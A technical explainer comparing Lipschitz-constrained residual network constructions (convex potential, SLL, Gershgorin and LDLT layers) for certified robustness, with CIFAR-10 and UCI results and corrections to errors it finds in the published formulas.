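### Results on CIFAR-10

The image classifiers trained in the two papers use the same four architectures, which have 27 to 135 layers. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the smallest and largest networks classified correctly, and the percentage for which the correct answer was certified at three radii.

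| Network | Correct | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential, small | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| Convex potential, largest | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL, small | 71.5 | 62.8 | 53.7 | 45.2 |
| SLL, largest | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |

SLL certifies many more images at the larger radii but classifies fewer correctly. The difference probably comes more from training than from the formula for $T$, since the two kinds of layer are so similar. Araujo and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200 and used a different loss, with an offset that rewards large margins. In their tests, increasing this offset raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered ordinary accuracy.

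The SLL figures come from an erratum. The original code added $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ to $q_i$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which made $T$ too small to guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With one neuron and $q=10^{-6}$, the change halves $T$, so the branch has gain $-4$ and the layer has Lipschitz constant 3 instead of 1. After the correction, the largest network's certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21%.

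### Diagonal dominance for deeper branches

With two or more hidden layers, a plain skip connection and a bound of 1 leave only constant branches. Juston and colleagues therefore scale the skipped signal. Their block is $y=Au+Br_n$, where $A$ and $B$ are diagonal matrices and $r_n$ is the last hidden signal, as before. To satisfy the cyclic inequality, they make its matrix diagonally dominant, which means that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The Gershgorin theorem then rules out negative eigenvalues. With two hidden layers and one ReLU in each, the conditions are

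$$\begin{aligned}L^2-a^2&\ge\lambda_1|w_1|+|ab|,\\2\lambda_1&\ge\lambda_1|w_1|+\lambda_2|w_2|,\\2\lambda_2-b^2&\ge\lambda_2|w_2|+|ab|.\end{aligned}$$

Working backwards, the third condition gives $\lambda_2$, the second gives $\lambda_1$, and the first limits $w_1$.

Only absolute values of the weights appear, so the conditions cannot distinguish a branch that opposes the skip connection from one that reinforces it. If some weights satisfy them, so do their absolute values, and with suitable biases the network with those weights has slope $|a|+|bw_2w_1|$ somewhere. The conditions therefore imply

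$$|a|+|bw_2w_1|\le L,$$

which is the elementary bound, so the construction loses the extra room that the full inequality gives to opposing branches.

Juston and colleagues tested the construction on a very easy problem, fitting $\tfrac12\sin x$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. Every network they trained produced a straight line, whatever the optimiser, activation, width or depth. They found that $\lambda_1$ had become very large, which forced the first layer's weights almost to zero and left only the skip connection. They concluded that the construction was unsuitable for approximating functions.

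For ReLU networks, better training could not have solved the problem at a small $L$. Let a function's total be the sum of the sizes of all rises and falls in its slope, with the slope taken as zero outside this interval. The input $x$ has a total of 2. Applying a ReLU cannot increase a function's total, and the total of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A network that satisfies the conditions therefore has a total of at most $2L$. The total for $\tfrac12\sin x$ is 5, so an accurate fit needs $L\ge2.5$, five times the function's true Lipschitz constant.

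### Eliminating one signal at a time

The construction in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* keeps the signs. It uses the factorisation $M=LDL^\top$, where the matrix $L$ (not the Lipschitz bound) is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal, and $D$ is block diagonal. The blocks of $D$ are the Schur complements we get by eliminating the signals in order, starting with $u$. If all of these blocks are positive definite, so is $M$.

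The first block is the coefficient of $\Delta u$,

$$D_0=L^2I-A^\top A.$$

The signal $u$ has links to $r_1$, through $W_1^\top\Lambda_1$, and to $r_n$, through $A^\top B$. Eliminating it therefore changes the blocks for $r_1$ and $r_n$ and creates a new link between these two signals. Eliminating $r_1$ then moves that link to $r_2$ and $r_n$, and so on. For $k=1,\dots,n-1$, the result is

$$\begin{aligned}D_k&=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kD_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k,\\H_k&=\Lambda_kW_kD_{k-1}^{-1}H_{k-1},\qquad H_0=A^\top,\end{aligned}$$

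where $H_kB$ is the link from $r_k$ to $r_n$ that the earlier eliminations create. When only $r_{n-1}$ and $r_n$ remain, they have two links, the ordinary one through $W_n$ and the one through $H_{n-1}B$. These have to be added before squaring:

$$\begin{aligned}D_n={}&2\Lambda_n-B^\top B-\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}B^\top H_k^\top D_k^{-1}H_kB\\&-(W_n^\top\Lambda_n+H_{n-1}B)^\top D_{n-1}^{-1}(W_n^\top\Lambda_n+H_{n-1}B).\end{aligned}$$

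For training, the paper sets every $\Lambda_k$ to $I$. With ReLUs this loses nothing, again because the neurons can be rescaled. The weights then come from free matrices $F_k$ through

$$W_k=\sqrt2\,Z_kD_{k-1}^{1/2},\qquad Z_k=F_k(\alpha I+F_k^\top F_k)^{-1/2},\qquad\alpha>0.$$

Each $Z_k$ has spectral norm below 1, so $D_k=2(I-Z_kZ_k^\top)$ is positive definite for any $F_k$. The skip matrix is $A=LZ_0$, with $Z_0$ defined in the same way.

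The recursion in the paper contains two errors. The first, a term $2\Lambda_j$ that should be $2\Lambda_{j-1}$, makes no difference when both are $I$. The second affects the certificate because the paper squares the two links in the last block separately, omitting the cross terms that capture whether the branch opposes or reinforces the skip connection.

For example, take $L=1$ and

$$y=0.6u+b\,\phi(\phi(0.8u)).$$

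With multipliers of 1, $D_0=0.64$ and $D_1=1$, and the printed formula accepts any $b$ between $-0.686$ and $0.686$. At $b=0.686$, the block's slope for positive inputs is $0.6+0.8\cdot0.686\approx1.15$, so the claimed bound of 1 is false. With the cross terms included, the allowed range is from $-1.12$ to $0.42$. The printed formula therefore allows reinforcing branches that are too strong and excludes some opposing branches that satisfy the bound.

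The repair is to complete the square in $B$. Define

$$\begin{aligned}P&=I+\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}H_k^\top D_k^{-1}H_k,\qquad Q=H_{n-1}^\top D_{n-1}^{-1}W_n^\top\Lambda_n,\\R&=2\Lambda_n-\Lambda_nW_nD_{n-1}^{-1}W_n^\top\Lambda_n.\end{aligned}$$

The condition $D_n\succeq0$ is then equivalent to

$$(B+P^{-1}Q)^\top P\,(B+P^{-1}Q)\preceq R+Q^\top P^{-1}Q.$$

The paper's formula for $B$ still works if we replace its right-hand side with this one and subtract $P^{-1}Q$ from the result. Training is still unconstrained, and the allowed weights are centred on an opposing branch instead of zero.

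### Scaling the skip or raising the bound

$D_0$ is zero for a plain skip connection with $L=1$. One remedy is to shrink the skip connection. With $A=0.9I$, $D_0=0.19I$ and the norm of $W_1$ can be up to 0.62, but ten such blocks reduce the signal passing through the skip connections to 35% of its original size. With $A=0.99I$, ten blocks keep 90% of the signal, but the limit on the norm of $W_1$ falls to 0.20.

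The other remedy is to keep the plain skip connection and raise $L$. If ten blocks share a total bound of 2 equally, each has $L^2=2^{0.2}\approx1.149$, so $D_0\approx0.149I$. For branches with two ReLUs in a row, an opposing gain can then be up to 0.52, by the earlier formula $\rho=4/(4-|a|)$, but a reinforcing gain can be at most 0.07.

### Tests on 121 data sets

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* compares six constructions on 121 classification problems from the UCI repository, a collection of mostly tabular data sets from fields such as physics and biology. Each network had four hidden layers of 32 to 512 neurons and was trained for at most 100 epochs, with four-fold cross-validation. LDLT-R is the residual version of the paper's own construction, and LDLT-L is the feedforward version. The comparison also includes SLL and the Sandwich layers that Wang and Manchester designed for feedforward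 networks.

The paper reports that LDLT-R improved on SLL by 3% to 13%. This gain is in certified accuracy and seems to be relative, since the median differences were less than two percentage points:

| Accuracy | Data sets where LDLT-R won | Data sets where SLL won | Median difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66 | 54 | 0.2 |
| Certified at 36/255 | 81 | 39 | 1.2 |
| Certified at 72/255 | 83 | 38 | 1.9 |
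| Certified at 108/255 | 83 | 38 | 1.9 |
| Certified at 1 | 80 | 35 | 1.8 |

The difference in ordinary accuracy was not statistically significant. Sandwich layers did significantly better than LDLT-R on all five measures. The feedforward LDLT-L had a higher mean ordinary accuracy than LDLT-R (72.2% versus 70.2%) but a lower certified accuracy at every radius.

The missing cross terms make the certified results for LDLT-R uncertain. If the training code uses the printed formula for $B$, some of its networks may have Lipschitz constants above the value used to certify them. The trained weights are public, so anyone could recompute the bounds with the corrected recursion. LDLT-L does not have this problem, because setting $A=0$ removes the cross terms.

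### What each construction gives up

Convex potential layers and SLL have no independent output weights and allow only one hidden layer per branch. A single such ReLU layer has a symmetric Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, wherever that matrix exists. It therefore cannot rotate a signal by 90 degrees, though two reflections in a row can. Meunier and colleagues leave open which functions a whole stack can represent. These restrictions keep training compute low, and Meunier and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,000 layers without normalisation.

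The Gershgorin construction allows deeper branches but discards the signs of the weights, so it loses the main advantage of the matrix inequality over the elementary bound. The corrected LDLᵀ construction keeps the signs and needs only a slightly smaller skip connection or a slightly larger bound.

Its main drawback is slow training, because every layer needs a matrix factorisation at every step. The paper replaces matrix square roots with Cholesky factors, which are triangular and take about an eighth as many operations, but warns that deep residual versions are still numerically unstable without more robust routines. It also describes the computation needed to train convolutional versions on CIFAR-10 as prohibitive, so it tests only small tabular problems.
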